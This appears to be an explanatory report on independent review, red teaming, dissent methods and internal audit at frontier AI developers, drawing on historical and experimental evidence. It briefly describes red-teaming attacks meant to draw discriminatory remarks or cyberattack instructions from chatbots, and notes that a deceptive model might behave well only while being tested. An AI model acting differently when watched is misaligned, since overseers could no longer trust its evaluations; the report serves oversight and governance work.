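# Independent review and internal dissent in AI development, and whether the law should require them

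## What independent review and dissent mean in an AI company

In an independent review, people who do not answer to those running a project assess its likely harms. Authentic dissent is an objection that the person raising it believes, whether or not anyone asked for it. Both matter at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because those companies still largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. Armies, intelligence services, banks and the Catholic Church had formal procedures for challenging decisions long before AI companies did, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

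### Who decides what, from training to release

Companies differ in detail and job titles change often, but companies tend to make decisions about a new model in the same order. Executives decide to build it and set the budget, the computing power and a rough date, and the board approves spending on that scale. The research team then chooses the data and design and runs the training, which can take months. Research leads make nearly all the decisions at this stage, and safety staff advise if consulted.

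Once a usable version exists, the safety team tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into computers. It compares the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules for testing models and deciding what safeguards they need. Staff often start using the model in their own work at about this time. Allowing this is also a decision, though it rarely gets as much attention as a launch. Product leaders decide who will get the model, in what form and when.

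The company then decides whether to release the model, delay it, change it or drop it. An executive, often the chief executive, normally makes this decision after hearing the safety team's findings and the product leaders' case. The board oversees the process but seldom votes on individual models.

The safety team supplies evidence for a launch decision that usually belongs to someone else. That decision comes late, when the company has already spent the money and perhaps promised a release date. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, divide the life of an AI system into seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and want someone to challenge the project from the start. At inception, the challengers would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who the system might hurt and what its makers "absolutely cannot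 allow it to do". Little work is lost if an objection succeeds at that stage, but a week before launch the same objection may mean scrapping a finished model.

### Three activities called red teaming

A red team is a group assigned to find ways a system or plan could fail or do harm. AI companies use the term for three different jobs.

- **Attacking the model.** Testers feed it hostile inputs to make it misbehave. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, give the example of pushing a chatbot into discriminatory remarks or instructions for a cyberattack.
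- **Testing the company's defences.** Security specialists try to break into the networks, trick staff into giving up passwords or get into the building. At a frontier developer the thing most worth stealing is the trained model itself.
- **Challenging the decision.** A group takes the plan and argues against it: whether to build this model, or whether to launch it now, to these users, with these safeguards.

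Reviewers can assess an AI project as a whole only by challenging the decision to go ahead with it. Testing the model by attacking it is far more familiar, and companies sometimes present such tests as if they served the same purpose. Suppose testers send ten thousand hostile prompts and the model refuses every one. That is reassuring about those prompts, but it doesn't show whether the company should sell the model to schools, whether its monitoring staff can cope with the first million users, or whether the company has any reason for its launch date other than a competitor's launch date. When an attack succeeds, engineers normally receive the finding as a fault to repair, and the project continues in the meantime.

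Even within their scope, red-team attacks find only what someone set out to look for. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that a system can seem free of discrimination because discrimination wasn't on the red team's list. Speakers at a 2024 workshop raised similar concerns about AI testing in general, as recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review of current practice which found that most evaluations examine the model in isolation. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people tend to measure what is easy to measure. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed to the gap between a model's performance in controlled safety tests and its behaviour once people are using it.

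Attacks on the model are still needed because they produce evidence that others can repeat and count. Without such evidence, a challenge to a launch is mostly opinion. But all three activities are called "red teaming", so a company that says it "red-teamed" a launch may mean any of them. In February 2024, the think tank IAPS asked the US standards agency to define and distinguish the types of AI red teaming. A year and a half later, Majumdar and colleagues still found no consensus on its scope, its structure or how to judge the results.

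### Four kinds of challenge and four questions about independence

Challenges to a decision also come from different sources. A devil's advocate is someone the organisation assigns to argue against a proposal, whatever that person believes. An authentic dissenter volunteers their own objection. Internal audit is a team inside the company that checks its risk management and reports to the board, not to management. An external reviewer is a person or organisation outside the developer that examines its models, claims or practices. The usual answers to the following four questions distinguish them.

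| | Who appoints the reviewer? | Who pays? | What may the reviewer see? | Who hears the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned challenge | Usually the executive who will make the decision | The company | What the project team hands over, unless the assignment grants more | That executive, sometimes the board |
| Authentic dissent | Nobody | The company, as salary for a different job | Whatever the job already shows, often one part in great depth | A manager first; after that, whoever will listen |
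| Internal audit | The board or its audit committee | The company, ideally from a budget the board controls | Records and staff across the company, at least on paper | The board |
| External review | Usually the company, sometimes a regulator | The company, a charity or the state | What a contract or a law allows | The company first; the public only if the terms permit |

An outside consultancy that the head of the project hires, briefs and pays is less independent than an internal auditor whom only the board can dismiss. Sincere dissent often does not count as independent review, because an engineer who objects to a launch usually reports to the people running it. That engineer may still know more about the danger than anyone else at the company. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a sincere dissenter improves a group's decisions more than someone assigned to play devil's advocate,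 but a company cannot schedule sincere dissent the way it can schedule a review.

### Where the practice came from

#### The devil's advocate

From the thirteenth century, the Catholic Church examined candidates for sainthood by a *contradictorium*, a procedure in which two sides argue before an impartial judge. Popular accounts date the devil's advocate, formally called the promoter of the faith, to 1587. *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification* (Gray, 2015), a thesis in Church law, puts the first permanent appointment in 1631. Under the 1917 code of Church law, the promoter had to raise objections to each candidate. An advocate for the candidate answered them, and the Church's advisers and cardinals weighed the arguments.

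In *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, John Paul II (1983) kept the office of promoter but changed its duties. The promoter, now also called the Prelate Theologian, chairs the meeting of theologians, votes in it and writes the report on it. He then attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert without a vote. None of these duties requires him to oppose anyone, and Gray concludes that the reform substantially weakened the adversarial procedure.

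In *Meet the modern-day 'devil's advocate' in the process of canonization*, the current promoter, Alberto Royo Mejía, gives Martínez-Bordiú a practical reason for the change: cases used to get stuck because one man had to study them all. Royo's appointment is listed in the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments (continued)* (2023). Catholic World Report, which ran the same interview, describes his function as the one the devil's advocate used to perform, but Gray is the better guide to the wording of the 1983 law. An organisation can keep the office and its nickname after the duty to object has gone, so it is worth checking whether the written rules still include that duty.

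#### The Israeli review unit and the "tenth man"

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and took its leaders by surprise. A commission of inquiry found that the leaders had received only one assessment, from the army's intelligence directorate, AMAN. According to the Jerusalem Post, one of the main outcomes of the inquiry was a review department inside AMAN known as *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

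Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes how Israeli military intelligence (AMAN) had its analysts' conclusions challenged. He had run AMAN's research division until the year before, and his account is favourable. Experienced officers whom the analysts respected wrote papers against the analysts' conclusions, and about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and all major decision makers. Besides this assigned challenge, AMAN allowed authentic dissent. Any analyst could write a "different opinion" memo against the conclusions of their own department. Few did, and Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessment may already have absorbed their views. He also writes that senior officers did not criticise those who wrote such memos, though that is harder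 to judge from the top of the hierarchy.

The film *World War Z* turned this history into the "tenth man" rule, under which the tenth person must disagree if the other nine agree. Majumdar and colleagues call that version somewhat fictionalised. Israel created a standing office with its own staff, which criticised assessments without waiting for everyone to agree. Israel's analysts also did not all agree in 1973 that the Arab troop movements posed no threat, contrary to the story behind the rule, which Majumdar and colleagues repeat. About a day before the attack, five of the six senior AMAN analysts working on Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but none of the political and military leaders who relied on AMAN knew this. A tenth man would have added another doubter without fixing the failure to pass doubts on to those leaders.

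The unit still existed fifty years later, when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. Hanauer and Connell (2024) found in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that Israeli intelligence had few processes that could credibly challenge established assumptions. Junior analysts and border sentries had repeatedly warned of a large attack, but their superiors ignored them. One senior officer replied to a sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." The failure shows that having a review unit guarantees little, but not that such units are useless, because it had other causes too, including a decision to move intelligence resources away from Gaza.

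Part of the explanation may be that such a unit depends heavily on its patron. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a book on the unit's history, reports that the unit's effectiveness rose and fell with how much AMAN's chief trusted its head. The book also describes the strain of the work. People tire of reviewers whose job is to unsettle them, and the reviewers sometimes miss what the analysts have already said or done.

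#### An American attempt that failed

The United States had also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and William Colby, then director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. In *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, Marchio (2023) traces the idea through a year of memos. "Everyone wants a challenge mechanism," one memo writer noted, and predicted a quarrel over the details.

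The managers whom Colby's staff interviewed had reasonable objections. They said that a person playing a role drifts towards extreme positions and everyone discounts their arguments, that some papers have deadlines too short for a second opinion, and that a policymaker who receives an artificial dissent cannot know what to do with it. But the staff also noticed that the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any real impact. No formal mechanism followed at the time. Anyone designing a review inside an AI company should expect the same preference from the people under review.

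#### Military red teams and "effective challenge"

Majumdar and colleagues trace the "red" in "red team" to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a table-top war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, using evaluators who played attackers. After the September 2001 attacks, the US military set up a different kind of red team, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question the assumptions in their own side's plans. AI companies mostly inherited the computer-security version, which helps explain why people now associate "red team" with writing hostile prompts.

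The best-known official advice for AI developers keeps something of both. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and a playbook to go with it, and is now revising the framework. The playbook recommends "effective challenge", an idea with roots in bank supervision: experts question important design and implementation decisions, and those experts have "the authority and stature to make such changes". That asks for more than a devil's advocate, who can write a memo and hope. NIST suggests several ways to get there:

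- separate teams for development, risk management and auditing, known as the three lines of defence
- red teams of outside experts or of staff independent of the people who build and run the system
- legal, compliance and risk staff who take part from the start of design
- protection for insiders who report serious problems

The playbook also suggests that impact assessments can inform "go/no-go" decisions and should take account of conflicts of interest. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* adds that the people who build a model should be separate from those who verify it. All of this is advice that a company can ignore without breaking any NIST rule. The playbook defines red teaming as adversarial testing of AI systems, but also lists it among the ways to challenge a deployment decision. A developer could read that as permission to test the model adversarially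 without questioning the decision to deploy it.

### What to ask of a claimed review

Fazelpour and colleagues warn that loosely defined red teaming can become a "rubber stamp", and they would ask who set the targets, who the testers were and why, and who decided what counted as success. Those questions carry over to any review, together with the four about appointment, pay, access and audience. A company that has held a real review should be able to answer these without much trouble:

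- Which decision was still open when the reviewers began, and who was going to make it?
- Who wrote their assignment, and what did it leave out?
- Why these people, and what happens to their next contract or promotion if they say no?
- Did anyone write down beforehand what result would delay or stop the launch?
- Which documents, staff or versions of the model did the reviewers ask for and not get?
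- Did the decision maker read their conclusions in their own words, or a summary by the project team?
- What did the company change afterwards, and who checked that the change worked? If it changed nothing, who gave the reason, and where is it on record?

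## Choosing who argues against a project

A company that wants someone to challenge a launch decision can assign a person to object, look for people who already disagree, split staff into teams with opposing plans, or ask everyone to imagine that the project has failed. Researchers have compared these methods for decades, mostly in short experiments with small groups. Assigning a critic usually works better than having none, but people who believe their own objections do more to make others reconsider.

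### How each method works

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent that can run code on customers' computers, and the launch is eight weeks away.

With a devil's advocate, the executive who will make the decision names one or more critics and gives them the launch plan and the evidence for it. The critics list the plan's assumptions (for instance, that customers will read the warnings before they grant access), attack the weak ones and write up the case against launching. They don't have to propose a better plan. The project team answers the critics and revises the plan, and the critics review it again.

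Management researchers call the method with opposing teams dialectical inquiry. One team writes down its recommendation and assumptions. A second team reverses those assumptions, as far as it plausibly can, and builds a rival plan on them, such as a release to two hundred customers with no access to live systems. The teams debate until they agree which assumptions survive, then write a joint recommendation. This takes more work, because the second team has to develop a plan of its own, but it gives the executive an alternative to choose.

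To find people who already disagree with a project, the organiser asks staff one by one, before any meeting, whether they would launch it and why. If executives announce their own view first, some staff will give polite answers instead of honest ones. The organiser then picks dissenters with relevant knowledge, gives them time and access to prepare, and has them argue in their own words in front of the person who decides.

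In a pre-mortem nobody has to come out against the project. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives these steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
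4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason, and they keep going round until the lists run out.
5. The project manager later goes through the reasons and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Contractors at US nuclear sites have refined the premortem. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), published by their industry group, EFCOG, recommends that participants spend up to twenty minutes silently writing down risks. The whole team then works out a response to each risk, and each person marks the three that worry them most. The paper also suggests adding "wild cards", experienced people with no direct connection to the project.

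Writers disagree about what pre-mortems are for. Koller and Lovallo recommend holding one after the decision to go ahead, to reduce the project's risks rather than reopen the decision. They also say neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run it. Majumdar and colleagues want pre-mortems before anyone starts developing the model. An executive who needs help deciding whether to launch should hold one while cancelling is still a realistic option, and should tell the participants that it is.

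### Assigned critics and opposing plans

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published the best-known comparison of the structured methods in 1986. Groups of business students worked on a strategy problem using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which members talk until everyone can accept the result. The two methods that provoke conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

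Part of the reason seems to be that polite discussion makes poor use of what individuals know. Schweiger and Sandberg's *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (1989) compared each group's work with the average of what its members had produced alone. Groups using either conflict method clearly improved on that average, in both their recommendations and their assumptions. The paper concluded that these methods make better use of members' abilities than consensus does.

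The advantage also appears outside student samples. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) followed fast-rising middle managers over time in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, and found that the two conflict methods again did better than consensus.

It is much less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than simply giving decision makers an expert's recommendation, but found no clear advantage for dialectical inquiry. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two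 experiments in which students and experienced managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry left groups better placed for the long term, and participants liked it best.

With results this mixed, a company can choose between a critic and a rival team on practical grounds. A rival team is worth the expense if there is a serious alternative to the plan, such as a smaller release, but a critic is enough if the only decision is whether to launch.

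### Role-play and real disagreement

The critics in those experiments were playing a part, and Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether that matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which each participant exchanged arguments about a compensation case with what seemed to be other people. The researchers had written the others' arguments in advance. Two of the supposed others shared the participant's preference for a low award, and in some groups a third, person B, argued for a high one. Some participants believed this was B's true opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers coded them.

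Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Participants in that experiment did not know what the advocate really thought. In a follow-up, some knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate privately disagreed, and some did not know the advocate's view. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions participants came up with. The authentic dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

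The most relevant case for a company is the advocate who believed the position they were assigned to argue. Everyone knew this advocate was sincere, yet they had less effect than a dissenter who hadn't been assigned the role. An engineer who sincerely opposes a launch may therefore lose influence once the boss appoints them official opponent.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The experiment examined how far each group sought out information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a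 bias towards supporting information, and confidence helped to explain why.

According to the proposed explanation, when a colleague sincerely objects, the others have to consider that they may have missed something, so they become less sure and search more widely. When they know the colleague is playing a role, they can attribute the objection to the role. They think of a reply, and may become more confident because they feel they have tested the plan. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth said that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". The 2002 experiment supports the claim about confidence, and the listed thoughts support the claim about replies, but neither shows the whole sequence.

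A dissenter can also help without being right. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member held different information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it, which psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate, but groups that began in disagreement did so more often, even when nobody's first choice was correct. An engineer who opposes a launch for a mistaken reason may prompt someone else to mention an important test result.

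### What pre-mortems find, and what they change

As Collins explains in *The premortem*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people who treated an outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible, but did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein cites this research to support the pre-mortem, but wrongly says it found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. EFCOG's guidance repeats a version of Klein's claim, and a consultant who offers to run a pre-mortem may repeat it too.

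Later studies give better support for pre-mortems. Collins describes an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics rated the answers. Teams that held a pre-mortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at spotting the rare, severe risks that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

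Pre-mortems also lower people's confidence in a plan, at least at first. Veinott and colleagues (2010), again according to Collins, had 178 students assess a plan for a flu lockdown. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. But once the students had thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. That recovery could be dangerous just before a launch, because writing "add monitoring" beside a risk is much easier than building the monitoring. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, likewise found that imagining failure lowered confidence more than imagining success, in an experiment with 53 students and a cybersecurity plan. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the exercise alone or in groups made no difference to confidence. A company could therefore collect people's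 reasons for possible failure individually, so that junior staff don't have to read theirs out in front of the chief executive.

Records from real projects also seem to favor pre-mortems but are harder to interpret. EFCOG counted 1,232 risks from 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, an average of about 32 in three hours. Of 425 risks that ended up in project registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems. But the pre-mortem came first, so later reviews could add only what it had missed, and the contractors were assessing a method they already used and liked. Miller, who led an outside red team that reviewed American military concepts from 2002 to 2007, recalls learning something new from every pre-mortem in a couple of dozen reviews. But Miller is an enthusiast for the method and had no comparison group.

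A team that lists many risks in a pre-mortem may still not change its plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 separate reasons it might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, yet surprisingly few teams cut anything. People who run a pre-mortem on their own project tend to look for ways to save it, so someone else should ask whether to go ahead.

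### AI models as devil's advocates

An AI company can easily have one of its own models write objections, and a model has no career to protect. Several recent experiments have tested what happens when a language model joins a group discussion.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 48 people in Korea, in 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide part of the junior's pay. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards an ambitious one. Each group held one discussion without AI and one in which OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a counterargument about every eight messages. With the AI, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological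 safety, the feeling that one can speak up without suffering for it, did not change significantly.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment by much the same team, with 96 people in 24 groups. In half of the groups, the junior could privately send an objection to the AI, which reworded it and posted it as its own. This relay was meant to protect juniors, but their psychological safety averaged 3.17 with it, compared with 4.25 without AI, and their satisfaction with the process averaged 2.92, compared with 3.79. In the other groups, where the AI only generated its own counterarguments, juniors' satisfaction reached 4.92. Across the experiment, the final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

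The juniors watched the seniors dismiss their views. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, also concludes that the majority discounted the messages because no human seemed to be behind them. This fits Nemeth's findings, because everyone knows that an AI critic is playing a role, and when the AI relays a sincere objection, the group doesn't see the person who believes it. Neither Korean experiment measured how well the groups decided.

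Two experiments with hidden-profile tasks had different results. In one, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some received one message urging them to share information, some had a human facilitator and some had GPT-4o as facilitator. The AI got the least active members to contribute more, so groups shared more information, but neither kind of facilitator improved the final choice.

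Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a newer model, GPT-5, and gave it more tasks. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when agreement came too quickly. The groups were choosing among three job candidates, and the model was not told which was best. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With AI, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, both when the model wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. This is the best evidence so far for using AI in this way. But because the model did all three tasks together, the result does not show how much the devil's advocacy contributed. The participants were also strangers who met once, by text.

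A company can sensibly use a model to draft objections before the meeting and to draw out information that nobody has mentioned. An employee who finds one of the objections convincing should present it as their own view. The company should be wary of relying on a model to criticise its own launch, because the model may share the blind spots of the people who trained it.

### From small groups to a launch worth billions

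Most of these participants had a page or two of information, an hour or less, and no stake in the outcome. People deciding whether to launch an AI model have thousands of pages of test results and no correct answer to check their decision against, and they may have spent two years on the model and own shares in the company. The experiments with managers suggest that the findings are not limited to students, but those managers had no stake in the plan either. People who do have a stake will probably find it even easier to dismiss someone playing a role. Participants also risked very little by dissenting, whereas an employee who opposes a launch has to keep working with the same people.

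Studies of real organisations are less encouraging about disagreement in general. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles about managers who disagree over strategy, notes that four decades of research had produced no consistent findings. But a lasting quarrel over a company's direction probably damages working relationships more than an objection to one launch does. *Minority dissent and team innovation* (2001) found that teams with more dissent from a minority produced more innovations, but only if members took a large part in making decisions, a condition that companies can influence.

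The experiments also leave out the best argument for assigning someone, which is that an assigned reviewer has time to investigate. Nemeth's team kept the arguments identical to isolate the effect of belief. In a company they would differ, because an assigned reviewer can spend three weeks reading logs and interviewing engineers, while a volunteer has to fit an objection around another job. The best arrangement is probably to find people who already have doubts and give them a reviewer's time and access. Their assignment should be to investigate whether the launch is safe, rather than to oppose it, so that everyone knows the conclusion they report is their own. If nobody has doubts, the organiser should ask more people before turning to a rival plan or a pre-mortem, which are reasonable substitutes.

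### Picking the reviewers

The experiments give only indirect guidance on whom to choose, so what follows is partly judgement.

**Expertise.** Reviewers should come from several fields and know enough that the project team cannot easily dismiss their objections. Majumdar and colleagues propose that technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the field where the model will be used for real-world effects. They note that most employees who do AI red teaming know little about law, ethics or history. For the coding agent, the group might include a security engineer, a lawyer, someone who handles customer complaints, and one of EFCOG's wild cards.

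At least one reviewer should be about as senior as the project's leader. In the larger Korean experiment, a junior person arguing alone rarely changed the outcome, and Israel's review unit relied on experienced officers.

Nemeth argues that a majority is powerful because it is unanimous, and that even one challenger who is wrong frees others to speak. But one person is easy to write off as difficult. Two or three reviewers are harder to dismiss and can still agree on a clear report.

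The job of arguing against projects should rotate, because colleagues tire of a permanent contrarian, as they did of Israel's review unit, and begin to dismiss the objections as just part of the role. Reviewers should change between launches but not during one, and a new reviewer should overlap with someone who has done the job before.

A reviewer's bonus should not depend on whether the launch goes ahead, and the project's leader should have no say in the bonus. Reviewers also should not be paid by the number of objections they raise, since a pre-mortem can produce thirty in an afternoon. It is fairer to judge reviewers a year later by which warnings proved sound and which problems they missed, and to give credit for a well-argued recommendation whether it was to go ahead or to stop.

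## Making reviewers inside the company independent

A reviewer whose bonus doesn't depend on a launch may still report to someone whose bonus does. Most listed companies, especially banks, deal with this by dividing responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, one of which answers to the board instead of management. Frontier developers have copied parts of this arrangement. NASA, the US nuclear regulator and US banks have tried to make their internal critics independent, with mixed results.

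### The three lines model

These are the "three lines of defence" that NIST suggests, now called the three lines model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes the groups roughly as follows:

1. The teams that build and sell the product own its risks and have to manage them.
2. Specialists in fields such as security, law and compliance help those teams, monitor their controls and challenge them.
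3. Internal audit checks the work of both groups and takes no part in running the business. It usually reports to the board through an audit committee.

Boards need internal audit because most directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they oversee, who may tell directors what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the figures the chief risk officer gives it on the size of the company's risks.

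The coding agent from the previous section is eight weeks from launch. The research and product teams are responsible for the risk that it deletes a customer's files, so they have to fix the fault. The safety team sets a test and a maximum failure rate. A safety committee reads the results and advises the executive who will decide. Internal audit reviews the process, perhaps months later, without repeating the test. It checks that the safety team tested the version customers received, that nobody raised the maximum failure rate after the results came back, and that the committee saw the failures. It then reports its findings to the board.

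An AI company's safety team is hard to place in this scheme. Staff who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are building the product, and if they also judge whether it refuses often enough, they are reviewing their own work. The company should give the two jobs to different people with different managers. A safety committee has a similar problem if its members are the executives who promised the launch date.

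Internal audit is the most independent of the three, but it usually happens after the decision, so it can't replace an independent review before launch. Auditors can still check whether the company's reviews are genuine.

### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

Schuett mainly argues that a company's tests for dangerous capabilities can go wrong in ways that the testers are badly placed to notice. As with red teaming, the company may never test for some ability, and laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use. The people who run tests during training often built the model and want to release it. A model capable of deception might also behave well only while someone is testing it.

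An auditor could examine how the company chose its tests, check how well early results generalise by using them to predict later ones, and sit in when staff discuss worrying findings. Schuett compares part of this work with the work of Anthropic's internal stress-testing team.

Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Pausing is expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. An auditor who attends the meetings and interviews the participants is more likely to notice this bias than a director who reads the final document.

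The second benefit is a better-informed board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because some members felt he had withheld important information. Altman returned, and some of the directors had to resign. Schuett admits it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed, and the example mainly shows how much can depend on what directors know. The third proposed benefit, a trusted contact for worried employees, goes beyond what internal auditors usually do.

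Schuett also describes the limits of audits. They annoy people and cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and an auditor who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months. Schuett thinks such a delay would have been good for society and perhaps for OpenAI. Executives find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Few people know both auditing and AI, so a company would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

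The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries, where studies associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be only because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Nobody could study the effect at frontier developers because, based on public information, none seemed to have an internal audit function.

### Four design choices

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, address the practical questions that Schuett left open: what to audit, who should audit it, how often, and what the auditors may see. They rate the options based on reasoning and on practice elsewhere, because there was still little to observe at AI companies.

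Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it, or how people make decisions about it. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, delay releases and go out of date as attackers find new methods. Audits of the surrounding systems cover matters such as who can access an unreleased model and whether staff would notice misuse. Audits of governance cover who may approve a release and what the board is told. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but a company can pass one while its controls fail. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities it had not patched.

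Several frontier developers already pay outsiders to test their models. Gomez and colleagues found little sign that anyone checks anything besides the models, so a new audit team would probably learn most by starting with systems and governance.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Its own auditors know how the company works and keep its secrets in-house, but outsiders may not believe them. Auditors recruited from the safety team may also end up judging controls they designed, unless the company makes them wait before they audit their old work. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company has to share sensitive data with it, and the firm has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice.

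Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and can withhold the most sensitive material from them. A company can also change how it staffs internal audit as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then used a mixture of outside auditors and its own staff, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house.

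Organisations usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but AI companies release models more often than that. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, so three launches could pass between audits. Routine quarterly audits would take too much of the safety team's time, but they make sense after a serious incident. Some organisations also run rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance. A rapid review of the coding agent would finish just in time if someone ordered it today. Software can check logs and access records continuously, but it also needs to be audited.

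Access matters most, because it sets a ceiling on what an auditor can conclude. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of material:

- organisation charts, policies and board minutes
- written procedures and descriptions of how systems work
- interviews, incident records and internal messages
- technical material, including logs, test results and the trained model itself

An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can confirm that sensible rules exist, but not that anyone follows them. At Boeing, audits connected with the 737 MAX found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Technical material is the most dangerous to share, since a thief who obtained the trained model could cause enormous harm. The company can still let auditors inspect this material in a secure room during a limited, monitored session. If it refuses even that, the auditors should write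 in their report that they can give only limited assurance and explain why.

### What the companies' safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 20% on governance, meaning who decides, who may challenge the decision and who checks. A company that copied the best promise any competitor had made on each point would have scored 75%, so most of the gap between the median and a full score could be closed with practices that at least one company has already committed to.

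| Score on governance criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 15% | 12% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Group that challenges management | 25% | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
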